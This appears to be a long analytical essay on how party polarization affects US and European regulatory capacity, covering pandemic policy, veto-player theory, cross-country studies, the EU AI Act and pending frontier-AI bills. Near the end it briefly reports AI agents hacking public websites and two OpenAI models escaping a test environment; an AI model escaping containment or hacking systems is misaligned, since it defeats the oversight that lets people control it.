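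Bollyky and colleagues compared COVID-19 death rates in all 50 states and Washington, DC, up to July 2022. After adjustment for age and common illnesses, the rates ranged from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. The governor's party made no significant difference, and five of the ten states with the lowest rates had Republican governors. But states where more people had voted for Trump in 2020 had higher death rates. Those states also tended to have less trust between people and more residents without health insurance, so the link with voting may partly reflect these differences. A state can do well overall even when one party's supporters do much worse than the other's. Ohio had one of the ten lowest rates, yet Wallace and colleagues found their gap between the parties' supporters mainly there.

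Health is harder to rule out. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) used a long-running survey of Americans born mostly between 1977 and 1982, with blood tests and death records. Liberals and conservatives were about equally healthy in 2008–2009, but by 2016–2018 the most conservative were the least healthy. About half of this gap arose because people who became conservative were less healthy than those who became liberal.

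Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2 percent of very liberal people in this group died of disease, and very conservative people were 1.1 percentage points more likely to die of it. Without Covid deaths, the gap is 0.8 points and just misses statistical significance. The comparison with 2018 and 2019 accounts for lasting differences in health between the parties, but not for a difference that was still growing. Some of the excess deaths among Republicans may therefore reflect a longer trend.

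Differences in compliance may contribute to that trend. In a 2024 survey of more than 21,000 people, Elder and O'Brian found that Republicans were slightly less likely than Democrats to trust their own doctor and follow the doctor's advice, even on matters unrelated to Covid. The differences were about 3 points on a 100-point scale, too small to explain much of the trend by themselves.

### What Washington did quickly in 2020

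While compliance was dividing along party lines, the federal government took one of the fastest large actions in its history. On March 25, 2020, two weeks after the World Health Organization called Covid a pandemic, the Senate passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act 96 to 0. The House approved it two days later by voice vote, and Trump signed it that afternoon. The law sent payments to most households, raised unemployment benefits and lent money to businesses.

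The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. The government paid for several vaccines at once and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before trials had finished, so companies could start manufacturing without risking heavy losses if a vaccine failed. In October, regulators asked for about two months of safety data on at least half of the trial participants, which ruled out authorization before the election. They authorized the first vaccine on December 11, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

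Both successes, the relief law and the vaccine program, needed the cooperation of relatively few people. Congress had to agree on spending, and the vaccine program had to work with a handful of companies that wanted the contracts. Neither required the public to give anything up. The relief law also benefited almost everyone and was funded by borrowing, so no group had a reason to fight it.

The agreement didn't last. In March 2021, with Biden in office, Congress passed another $1.9 trillion in relief through reconciliation with no Republican votes. Republicans reasonably objected that the economy was already recovering. But the presidency had also changed parties, and Frances Lee's theory that parties oppose each other's successes would predict the same vote.

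### Public-health powers since the pandemic

Health officials have since lost some of their authority. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening public-health powers by September 2021. Some laws barred mask or vaccine requirements, and others let legislators cancel emergency orders. Republicans led most of these efforts, sometimes against other Republicans. In Ohio, the Republican legislature overrode Republican governor Mike DeWine's veto to gain the power to end his health orders. Supporters argued that orders affecting everyone's daily life shouldn't continue for months without a vote by elected legislators. That argument is serious, but a legislature may act too slowly when cases double every few days.

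The Supreme Court also limited federal power. In January 2022 it blocked a rule requiring large employers to have workers vaccinated or tested weekly, reasoning that the 1970 workplace safety law covered job hazards and not public health in general. Congress could have authorized the rule with a new law, but such a law would not have passed a Senate with 50 Republicans.

The main federal preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, lapsed on September 30, 2023. Both parties had supported its earlier renewals. This time House Democrats opposed the Republican version, largely because it did little about drug shortages, while a Senate committee approved a bipartisan one. Negotiators put a renewal into a spending package in December 2024, but Republican leaders dropped it after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package as a whole. Most of the programs continued because Congress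 kept funding them, but one that rewarded companies for developing drugs against biological threats expired.

Federal vaccine policy has changed the most. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. Only one Republican senator voted against him. In June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, and in August his department began winding down 22 vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the mRNA technology behind the first Covid vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC, which had recommended vaccinating every child against 17 diseases, cut the number to 11. Kennedy said the changes would restore public trust. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups have challenged his vaccine policies in court.

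Trump's administration paid for the first mRNA vaccines, and Trump later appointed Kennedy, the health secretary who cancelled later mRNA projects, so policy reversal between parties doesn't explain the cancellations well. Trump's voters had turned against Covid vaccines by then, which made Kennedy a more acceptable choice. Polarization may also have helped Kennedy in the Senate, where Republicans who voted against him would be defying a president popular with their party's voters.

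Vaccine advice now differs by state. In September 2025, California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations. The same day, Florida's government announced that it wanted to end every school vaccine requirement. If people discount advice from a president they voted against, Democrats should now be the ones who ignore the CDC, though that may mean vaccinating their children more fully than it recommends.

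One measles case can infect 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity, so outbreaks die out only when roughly 92 to 94 percent of people are immune. The share of American kindergartners vaccinated against measles fell from about 95 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25, before most of Kennedy's changes could have had any effect. A further drop of a few points, mostly among one party's supporters, could leave their communities open to outbreaks while barely changing the national average.

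## Comparisons between countries

In the United States, the parties have moved apart within a system where most new laws need the House, 60 senators and the president. American evidence alone can't show whether the damage to regulatory capacity comes from polarization or from the number of people who can block a bill. Other countries combine polarized parties with different institutions, so comparing them helps separate the two explanations.

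### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) compares political systems by counting their veto players in three steps. He starts with the bodies whose consent the constitution requires, such as the parliament in Greece, or the House, the Senate and the president in the United States. Where a stable coalition controls one of these bodies, he replaces the body with the parties in the coalition. He then drops any veto player whose policy position lies between those of two others, because the one in the middle will accept any change that both of the others accept.

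The French president's signature on government decrees is a formality when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. But when President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and the majority had to pass them through parliament as ordinary laws.

Polarization produces larger policy reversals where parties take turns governing alone, and more gridlock where laws need the support of both. A single party with a parliamentary majority, as in Britain, is the only veto player, so it can pass its bills however strongly the opposition objects, but the opposition can undo them after winning an election. Suppose two parties sit at −0.2 and 0.2 on the left-right scale and later move to −0.4 and 0.4. If they take turns governing alone, each change of government moves policy by 0.4 at first and by 0.8 later. If every law needs both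 parties, no policy between their positions can change, and this gridlock interval widens from 0.4 to 0.8.

Carbon pricing followed roughly this pattern. Australia's Labor government introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and a conservative government repealed it two years later, once new senators had taken their seats. The US Congress never passed a carbon price.

Under Tsebelis's rules, a perfectly disciplined American party that held the House, the Senate and the presidency would count as one veto player. Polarization has made the parties more disciplined, so unified government should have become more like a parliamentary majority, apart from the Senate's 60-vote rule. Curry and Lee's record of majority parties' failed priorities suggests the resemblance is limited, because majorities often fail when their own members disagree.

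*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on about 5,600 social, labor, economic and tax reforms in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. The data on reforms came from more than 1,000 country reports written for businesses and governments, and the data on each party's position came from its election manifestos. Across all governments, the distance between a coalition's most left-wing and most right-wing parties had no clear effect on the number of reforms.

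In coalitions that needed every member for a majority, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the ideological distance between the parties went from its smallest to its largest value. A surplus party has less power to block a reform because the others can outvote it, and a minority government also needs votes from outside the cabinet.

Distance between successive governments had the opposite effect. The predicted number of reforms rose from about 18 to 25 a year as a new government's position moved further from those of its recent predecessors. A polarized country whose governments alternate may therefore change its laws more often than a moderate one. But the count includes repeals as well as new protections, so more reforms don't necessarily mean better regulation. The study also didn't specifically cover chemicals, banks or other technical risks.

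The European Union changed its voting rule while its member governments stayed the same. Until the Single European Act of 1987, an informal agreement let any national government block a decision. The Act made it practical to pass laws by qualified majority (more than a simple majority but less than unanimity), and within five years the EU had passed hundreds of laws and completed its single market. Tsebelis attributes the change to the loss of individual vetoes. But the governments had also agreed on the goal of a single market, which probably explains both the new rule and some of the laws.

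### Building for a hostile successor

A government that can pass laws may still decide not to build an agency that its opponents will inherit. Suppose a government has an even chance of re-election, and training a team of chemical inspectors costs its supporters 10 this term. The inspectors start work next term. Their work is worth 16 to those supporters if the government wins, but if it loses, the value depends on how the other party uses them.

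| | Value if the government wins | Value if the rival wins | Average | Worth the cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival has similar aims | 16 | 12 | 14 | Yes |
| Rival has hostile aims | 16 | 0 | 8 | No |
| Hostile rival, but a disaster may unite the parties | 16 | 8 | 12 | Yes |

A government facing a hostile rival will train the inspectors only if its chance of re-election is above 62.5 percent. The last row adds a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which either party would use the inspectors in the same way, which makes training them worthwhile again.

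This is a simplified version of a model by the economists Besley and Persson, in *The Origins of State Capacity*. In their version, two groups compete for power over two periods, and the group in power can invest in the state's ability to collect taxes and enforce contracts. The next government spends the revenue on public goods if something like a war makes them valuable enough, and otherwise on its own supporters. The current government invests more when it is more likely to stay in power. This effect is larger when each group favors itself more strongly, which Besley and Persson suggest could also represent a more polarized society.

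The model therefore predicts the most damage where governments change often and the parties want very different things. Either condition does less damage without the other, and one-party dominance can even encourage investment. Besley and Persson's example is the Whig party's control of the British Parliament from 1715 to 1759, when taxes rose from 16 to 20 percent of national income.

The United States has close elections and parties that are far apart, yet Democrats still created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. In the example, the bureau's protections against a hostile president would raise the value of 0 in the table. Such protections are weaker now that presidents can fire the heads of most independent agencies, so a future Congress may have less reason to create an agency like it.

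### Waiting for the other side to pay

Both parties may agree that a problem needs fixing and still delay because each wants the other to bear most of the burden. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) uses this idea to explain why countries let large budget deficits and high inflation continue. It describes the delay as a war of attrition, in which each group waits for the other to give in.

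Suppose cleaning up a polluted river will cost 10. Whichever side gives in first pays 7 and the other pays 3, and every year of delay costs each side 1. Waiting a year costs a side 1 but could save it 4, so waiting is worthwhile if the other side has more than a 25 percent chance of giving in during that year. If the split were 5.5 to 4.5, waiting would never be worthwhile, because it could save a side at most 1, which is what the delay costs.

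Polarization could lengthen the delay by making it more painful to give in. If conceding a victory to the other party adds a loss of 2, a side will wait even when its opponent has only a 17 percent chance of giving in. A crisis shortens the delay by making each year of it more harmful. State chemical laws may also have made delay more harmful to American manufacturers before the 2016 reform.

*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) used the model to study a large sample of countries. Governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, soon after taking office, when one party controlled the government with a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. Angelova and colleagues found about 26 percent more reforms in years when the economy shrank. These results support the idea that crises and concentrated power end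 delays, but neither study measured how quickly governments regulate new technologies.

### What the cross-country statistics measure

In *Political Polarization and the Size of Government* (2008), Lindqvist and Östling measured polarization by how widely answers varied in surveys of about 1,000 people in each of 74 countries. Respondents answered four questions about economic policy, such as whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for people's welfare, on a scale from 1 to 10. On the welfare question, the standard deviation was 3.44 in Brazil and 2.22 in Sweden.

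Among 33 strong democracies, polarization one standard deviation higher was associated with government consumption 4.0 percentage points lower as a share of total consumption. The estimates for the other three questions ranged from 2.0 to 6.1 points. There was no clear relationship in the 39 weaker democracies and undemocratic countries.

Lindqvist and Östling use this difference to address reverse causation, the possibility that a small government makes people disagree more. They argue that if government policy caused the disagreement, the same pattern should appear whether or not citizens have much say over policy. They concede that public spending might bring people together only in democracies, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

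Their result is also weak evidence about regulators. Inspectors and toxicologists cost far less than schools and hospitals, so a country can have a small government and a competent chemicals agency. The survey measure, the spread of opinion, doesn't capture people sorting into parties by ideology, which can make Congress harder to manage.

Cárdenas and Tuzemen (2010), in *Under-Investment in State Capacity*, tested a version of Besley and Persson's model with data on tax revenue, government effectiveness and ease of doing business for up to 154 countries. They measured instability partly by the share of years a country had spent in civil war, and measured the causes in earlier years than the outcomes. More stable countries had more capacity, and the benefits of stability were smaller where incomes were more unequal.

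Because the wars came earlier, the weakness of today's states is less likely to have caused them. But a state that was already weak in 1950 may have suffered a civil war because of that weakness and remained weak ever since. Civil war is also a poor stand-in for peaceful changes of government, so we can't use the results to estimate how much a Democratic administration under-invests because it expects a Republican one to follow.

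Polarization may help control corruption. *Political Polarization as a Constraint on Corruption* (Brown, Touchton and Whitford, 2011) compared 50 to 102 countries a year from 1996 to 2004. Countries with highly polarized parties scored about half a point better on the World Bank's index of how well people think a government controls corruption, which runs roughly from −2.5 to 2.5. Moderate polarization made no difference. Brown and colleagues argue that an opposition party is more willing to expose wrongdoing if it never expects to join the government in a coalition.

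But their measure gives the lowest score both to countries where the executive's party holds a legislative majority, however far apart the parties are, and to countries without competitive elections. The result may therefore partly reflect the benefits of a strong opposition and real elections, although they controlled for democracy. Exposure also works only if voters care about it. VoxDev's research review *Political Polarisation* (2025) reports that strong partisans discount information about politicians' performance, and that such information sometimes backfires.

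Newer cross-country work mostly studies growth and the survival of democracy, not the quality of regulation. *Impact of Political Polarization on Economic Conditions* (Ginn and Saadaoui, 2025) studied 139 economies and found that polarization reduced output growth and investment. It used local projections, which estimate how an economy develops in each year after a change in polarization. This makes it clearer whether polarization came before the slowdown, but something else, such as an approaching debt crisis, could still cause both.

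Chong and Gradstein also look at timing in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*. In their data for 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, polarization rose before democracies collapsed, so the collapses probably didn't cause the polarization. A struggling government might have caused both, though.

*Political Polarization and Economic Growth*, a study of 75 countries from 1990 to 2019, found that polarization harmed growth less where governments were better at achieving their policy goals. If so, weak capacity makes polarization more damaging, whether or not polarization erodes capacity. Polarized countries with capable agencies could then look healthy for years while those agencies lost staff.

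### The European AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act shows that regulation can stall without two hostile parties. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the national governments adopted it unanimously that May. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants.

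Those duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

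The European Commission justified the delay mainly by arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Businesses had also lobbied for more time, and European leaders worried about falling behind the United States and China. The unfinished standards resemble the unfinished rules after Dodd-Frank, and they would have been a problem even in a country without party conflict. The EU's slow work on REACH is another example.

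Some of the delay may still reflect a change in political aims, because the 2024 elections produced a Parliament further to the right than the one that had approved the act. American agencies often let a legal deadline pass and wait for a lawsuit. When the EU's preparations ran late, it instead changed the law, about eight months after the Commission proposed the delay, and used the same amendment to ban apps that create fake nude images. Revising a technology law this quickly allows a legislature to correct mistakes, but it also gives companies that want weaker rules a reason to lobby again before December 2027.

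## Whether economic disruption deepens polarization

European leaders delayed parts of the AI Act partly because they feared falling behind economically. Economic trouble can also affect regulation indirectly, by changing whom voters elect. The feared result is a loop in which disruption polarizes politics, polarization weakens regulation, and weaker regulation allows more disruption.

The loop is dangerous only if every step in it is fairly strong. Suppose a disruption of size 1 produces polarization of size a, each unit of polarization weakens regulation by b, and each unit of weaker regulation lets through further disruption of size c. One trip around the loop adds a disruption of abc, and the total after many trips is

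$$1 + abc + (abc)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - abc}$$

as long as abc is below 1. If a, b and c are all 0.9, the total is 3.7 times the original disruption. If they are all 0.5, it is only 1.14 times. If two of them are 0.9 and the other is 0.1, it is 1.09 times, so one weak step is enough to keep the loop small. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but there is good evidence on whether disruption polarizes politics at all.

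### Chinese imports and Congress

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 percent in 2000 to 15.1 percent in 2010. The competition closed factories in some parts of the United States and barely affected others, so researchers can compare places within the country over the same years. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) compared 432 congressional districts. They measured a district's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in each industry, weighted by how many local people worked in it beforehand. Strong American demand can also raise imports, so they isolated the growth that came from China's increasing ability to export.

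Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican rose by about 13 points more in the more exposed district, and the chance of electing a moderate Democrat fell by about 11 points more.

Republicans did not win more votes overall in exposed districts. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that Democrats gained votes in districts safe for either party, while Republicans gained in competitive ones, where a few points decide the seat.

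Replacing moderates in this way widens the gap between the parties even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose each party has ten members, five of them 0.2 from the center and five 0.5 from it, so that the party averages are 0.7 apart. If Republicans at 0.5 take two seats from moderate Democrats, both averages move outwards and the gap grows to 0.76. Earlier research that Autor and colleagues cite found that, up to 2008, trade was the only issue on which members from exposed districts had changed how they voted.

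Donations from the most liberal third of donors also grew about 35 percent more in the exposed district, and those from the most conservative third grew about 23 percent more, with no clear change among moderate donors. Exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties with a non-Hispanic white majority and liberal Democrats elsewhere, in both cases at the expense of moderate Democrats. Autor and colleagues suggest that groups compete harder for public money when jobs disappear, or that hardship strengthens people's attachment to their own racial or ethnic group, but they can't separate these explanations.

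They call their evidence "strong though not definitive", which seems right. The gain for conservative Republicans is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the loss for moderate Democrats could be zero. It is also puzzling that most of the growth in imports was over by 2008 but the Republican gains appeared only in 2010, after the financial crisis and the rise of the Tea Party. Perhaps voters react slowly, or perhaps losing factories made places more receptive to a movement that had other causes.

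Comparing districts also can't measure the national effect. If lost jobs change what a party stands for everywhere, unexposed districts change too, and the comparison misses this. Chinese imports can't explain how American polarization began, because the parties had been moving apart for about 25 years before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

### Elections after financial crises

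Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015), in *Going to Extremes*, collected results from 827 elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. In the five years after a systemic banking crisis, far-right parties' share of the vote rose by about 30 percent on average, which would take a party from 10 percent of the vote to 13, while the far left made no comparable gain. In Norway, for example, the right-wing populist Progress Party's share rose from 3.7 percent in 1985 to 13 percent in 1989, after a banking crisis in 1987.

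The effect seems specific to financial crises. Normal recessions had little or no political effect, and deep slumps without a banking crash had much weaker effects, although they shrank the economy by an average of 5.8 percent a year. In their 2015 summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch suggest that voters see a banking crisis as the inexcusable result of policy failure and favoritism, and resent the bailouts. If blame matters this much, the political effect of AI may depend more on whether voters think somebody chose to eliminate jobs than on how many jobs it eliminates.

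Most of these effects faded within ten years. American polarization has grown for half a century, so occasional crises can't explain it unless each one has a lasting effect. One effect that did last was an increase in the number of parties in parliament. This matters most in countries with coalition governments, where an extra partner can be an extra veto player.

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, used data on up to 70 countries to test whether crises also make reform harder. After a banking crisis, the governing parties' share of the vote fell by more than 6 points, from an average of 56 percent, and the opposition's rose by 8 points. The measure covers whichever government was in power, so the fall doesn't only reflect voters punishing the parties in office when the crisis hit. In surveys from 60 countries, there were usually more people at the political extremes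 and fewer moderates after a crisis. In American surveys the shift was negligible.

Mian and colleagues described the evidence for gridlock as "less clear-cut" than the evidence for polarization. They scored seven kinds of financial policy from 0 to 1, with higher scores mostly meaning freer markets. Scores changed after crises, but typically by much less than 0.1. For comparison, adopting the first Basel agreement on bank capital would raise the score for supervision by about 0.33. The researchers couldn't tell whether large reforms became less likely after crises.

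Large reforms after a crisis seemed to be rarer where the governing coalition was weak, and the ideological distance between the parties mattered less than the coalition's strength. Dodd-Frank fits this pattern, since Democrats passed it while they held one of the largest Senate majorities in decades. A disruption that makes the parties dislike each other may therefore damage regulation less than one that leaves no coalition with enough votes to govern.

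### Robots in western Europe

Robots are a closer comparison to AI than imports or bank failures. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a misleading measure of exposure, because a welder replaced by a robot may now work as a security guard. They therefore estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots arrived, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was installing robots.

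People at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University in Milan, where the researchers worked. This is a large difference, since average support for these parties was about 5 percent. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link with radical-right voting remained after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigration and worry about social status. If robots caused some of that hostility and worry, the controls would remove part of the robots' effect from the estimate.

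Losing work to a machine doesn't have to push people to the right. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig says he suspects that the decline of labor unions helps explain why it did. He also describes robots as one of many causes of the change in voting.

### Inequality

According to McCarty and colleagues, income inequality and party polarization both fell for about seven decades before they began rising together in the 1970s. The shared fall makes a coincidence less likely, but the two trends reversed direction only once, and immigration fell and rose with them.

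McCarty and colleagues' account also makes it difficult to treat inequality as the cause. High earners became more likely to vote Republican than they had been in the 1950s and 1960s, but McCarty and colleagues attribute this mostly to the party's own move to the right on economic policy. They also argue that polarization increased inequality, because gridlock let the minimum wage lose value and left the lowest-paid workers further behind. This is close to a feedback loop, in which polarized politics produces some of the inequality that may polarize it further. Autor and colleagues object that one can't tell from the parallel rise of inequality and polarization which economic shocks increased partisanship, so they studied imports.

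### Why AI could be different

Autor and colleagues argue that job losses from factory closures became politically important because they were concentrated in particular towns, which made them easy to recognize. AI affects a different group of people. The Kiel Institute's *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026) lists data analysts, software developers and translators among the most exposed workers, and construction laborers and nursing aides among the least. Office workers vote for both parties and live in every large city. If a firm hires fewer graduates, the loss is less visible than a factory closure, and the people it would have hired may never know.

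The evidence that AI is already reducing young people's employment is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, without a discernible fall in total headcount. Canada's statistics agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

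*The Politics of AI*, a 2026 paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI than Republicans do, mainly because of their skills and the kinds of jobs they hold. If Democratic-leaning professionals in safe urban districts suffer most of the economic losses, few seats will change parties, though more liberal Democrats might replace moderate ones in primaries. The effects would be harder to predict if the losses were spread across competitive suburbs.

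Supporters of the two parties may diverge in their beliefs about losing jobs to AI before they diverge in actual job losses. *The Politics of AI* found no reliable difference through 2025 in how likely the two groups thought they were to lose their jobs to AI, but a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened by the first quarter of 2026. That is one quarter's data, but occupations change slowly, so a gap that opened this quickly probably came from what people were hearing.

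Fear of job losses can also reduce trust, whatever happens to employment. In experiments in the United States and Britain, people told that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. People in every party can lose trust at once, so a loss of trust isn't the same as polarization. But it could still make regulation harder, since European regions with lower trust had more deaths early in the pandemic.

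Early evidence on how workers exposed to AI vote is contradictory. *How does AI occupational exposure impact workers' political behaviour?* links exposure to support for the radical right in 26 European countries, and attributes this to lower political trust and people blaming migration for their difficulties. Other European survey research links exposure to support for the mainstream right instead.

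Office workers also disagree among themselves. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of more than 5,600 people in four countries, compared the political views of people who want different things from their work. These groups' judgments of AI's political effects differed at least as much among white-collar and high-income workers as among manual and low-income ones. Shared exposure to AI is therefore unlikely to turn office workers into a single voting bloc.

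### How parties talk about AI and work

Parties have begun to take positions before the economic effects are clear. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The researchers used word lists in many languages to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model that was not shown the speaker's party then picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and which responses the speaker proposed. On 538 speeches that a human had also coded, the model and the human agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work.

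| Response | Share of all responses proposed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | Workplace safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria |
| Training | 20.6% | Reskilling, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

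AI is still the subject of few speeches, though its share of all speeches rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. About a third of the recent AI speeches concerned work, or roughly one speech in 175 overall.

Parties differed little in how often they discussed AI and work, but they disagreed about whether AI was a threat or an opportunity. The radical left described it as a threat in about nine in ten of the speeches that took a clear view, and most often proposed regulation. Greens leaned toward seeing a threat but proposed investment about as often as regulation. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates and mostly favored investment. Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and the radical right described AI as an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of speeches that took a clear view, and mainly proposed investment. All the party families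 proposed training at similar rates, probably because it suits both those who want faster adoption and those who want to protect workers.

Even among parties of the same ideological family, those in government were more likely to stress opportunity and investment, while those in opposition were more likely to stress threats and regulation. This pattern fits Frances Lee's argument about competition for office, though Chueri and Törnberg don't claim that entering government causes the change. A party that demands limits on AI in opposition may lose interest in them once it has to answer for economic growth. Parties would then swap some of their positions on AI when power changed hands, even if their principles stayed the same.

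AI seems to be dividing parties along existing left–right lines, but unevenly, because most party families favor adoption. A polarized legislature should find it easier to agree on subsidies and training than on restrictions. Where a law needs votes from the right, as in the US Senate, restrictions on workplace AI would face the same obstacle as climate bills.

Speeches are only an early guide to votes, and politicians risk little by making them. The study covers only AI and work, so it is not direct evidence about laws on dangerous AI systems. Even among the speeches that favored regulation, the largest topic was copyright and protection for creative work, at 36.1 percent, and the smallest was control of workers by algorithms, at 13 percent.

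The radical right's position is the least stable part of this pattern. Workers exposed to robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties, yet these parties' members of parliament now favor adopting AI, usually in the name of national competitiveness. If their voters start losing work to AI, the parties could keep supporting it and blame immigration, as some exposed workers apparently do already. They could also turn against AI, which would split the right and put some of its members on the same side as the radical left. Legislatures could then pass restrictions that the present division blocks.

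## Where American parties stand on AI oversight

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have agreed on at least one AI law. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish people's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI. The House had passed it 409 to 2. Its main Senate sponsors, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, later tried to write a law on the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Their talks had stalled by the end of September 2026, and Congress had not passed any general law on frontier AI by the midterm elections.

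### The ban on state AI laws

A major vote on AI in Congress concerned who should regulate it rather than how. In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, by 215 votes to 214. No Democrat voted in favor, but members were voting on the whole tax bill, so the split is weak evidence of where the parties stood on the ban. The Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have opposed it.

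Senate Republicans kept a version of the ban and tied it to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure so that it would qualify for reconciliation. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

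The margin exaggerates the agreement, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once it was clear that it would lose. The defeat is better evidence of where the parties stand. Republicans held 53 seats and needed no Democratic votes, so the ban failed because they disagreed with one another.

By November 2025, Republican leaders were looking for another way to ban state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered adding the ban to the annual defense bill, but that bill also became law without it. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones.

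An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so Trump also ordered his staff to recommend federal legislation to override state laws that conflict with his AI policy, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026). Republicans need Democratic votes to pass such a law in the Senate unless they can do it through reconciliation.

### Bills with sponsors from both parties

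The most prominent frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026 all have sponsors from both parties. They differ mainly in what they would require of developers and which department they would put in charge.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | One Republican and one Democratic senator | A federal program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy |
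| FRONTIER Act | Three Republicans and three Democrats in the House | Published risk plans, independent audits and incident reports | Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | One Democrat and one Republican in the House | The ability to slow down, suspend or shut down a model | Homeland Security |

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced their AI testing bill in September 2025. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and that industry-led testing was not enough (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley says the Trump administration already does some testing informally, and he wants a law to ensure it continues.

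Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill would authorize emergency orders against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, after consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

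The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. That draft also covered the workforce, education and research (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored it, credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the draft (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

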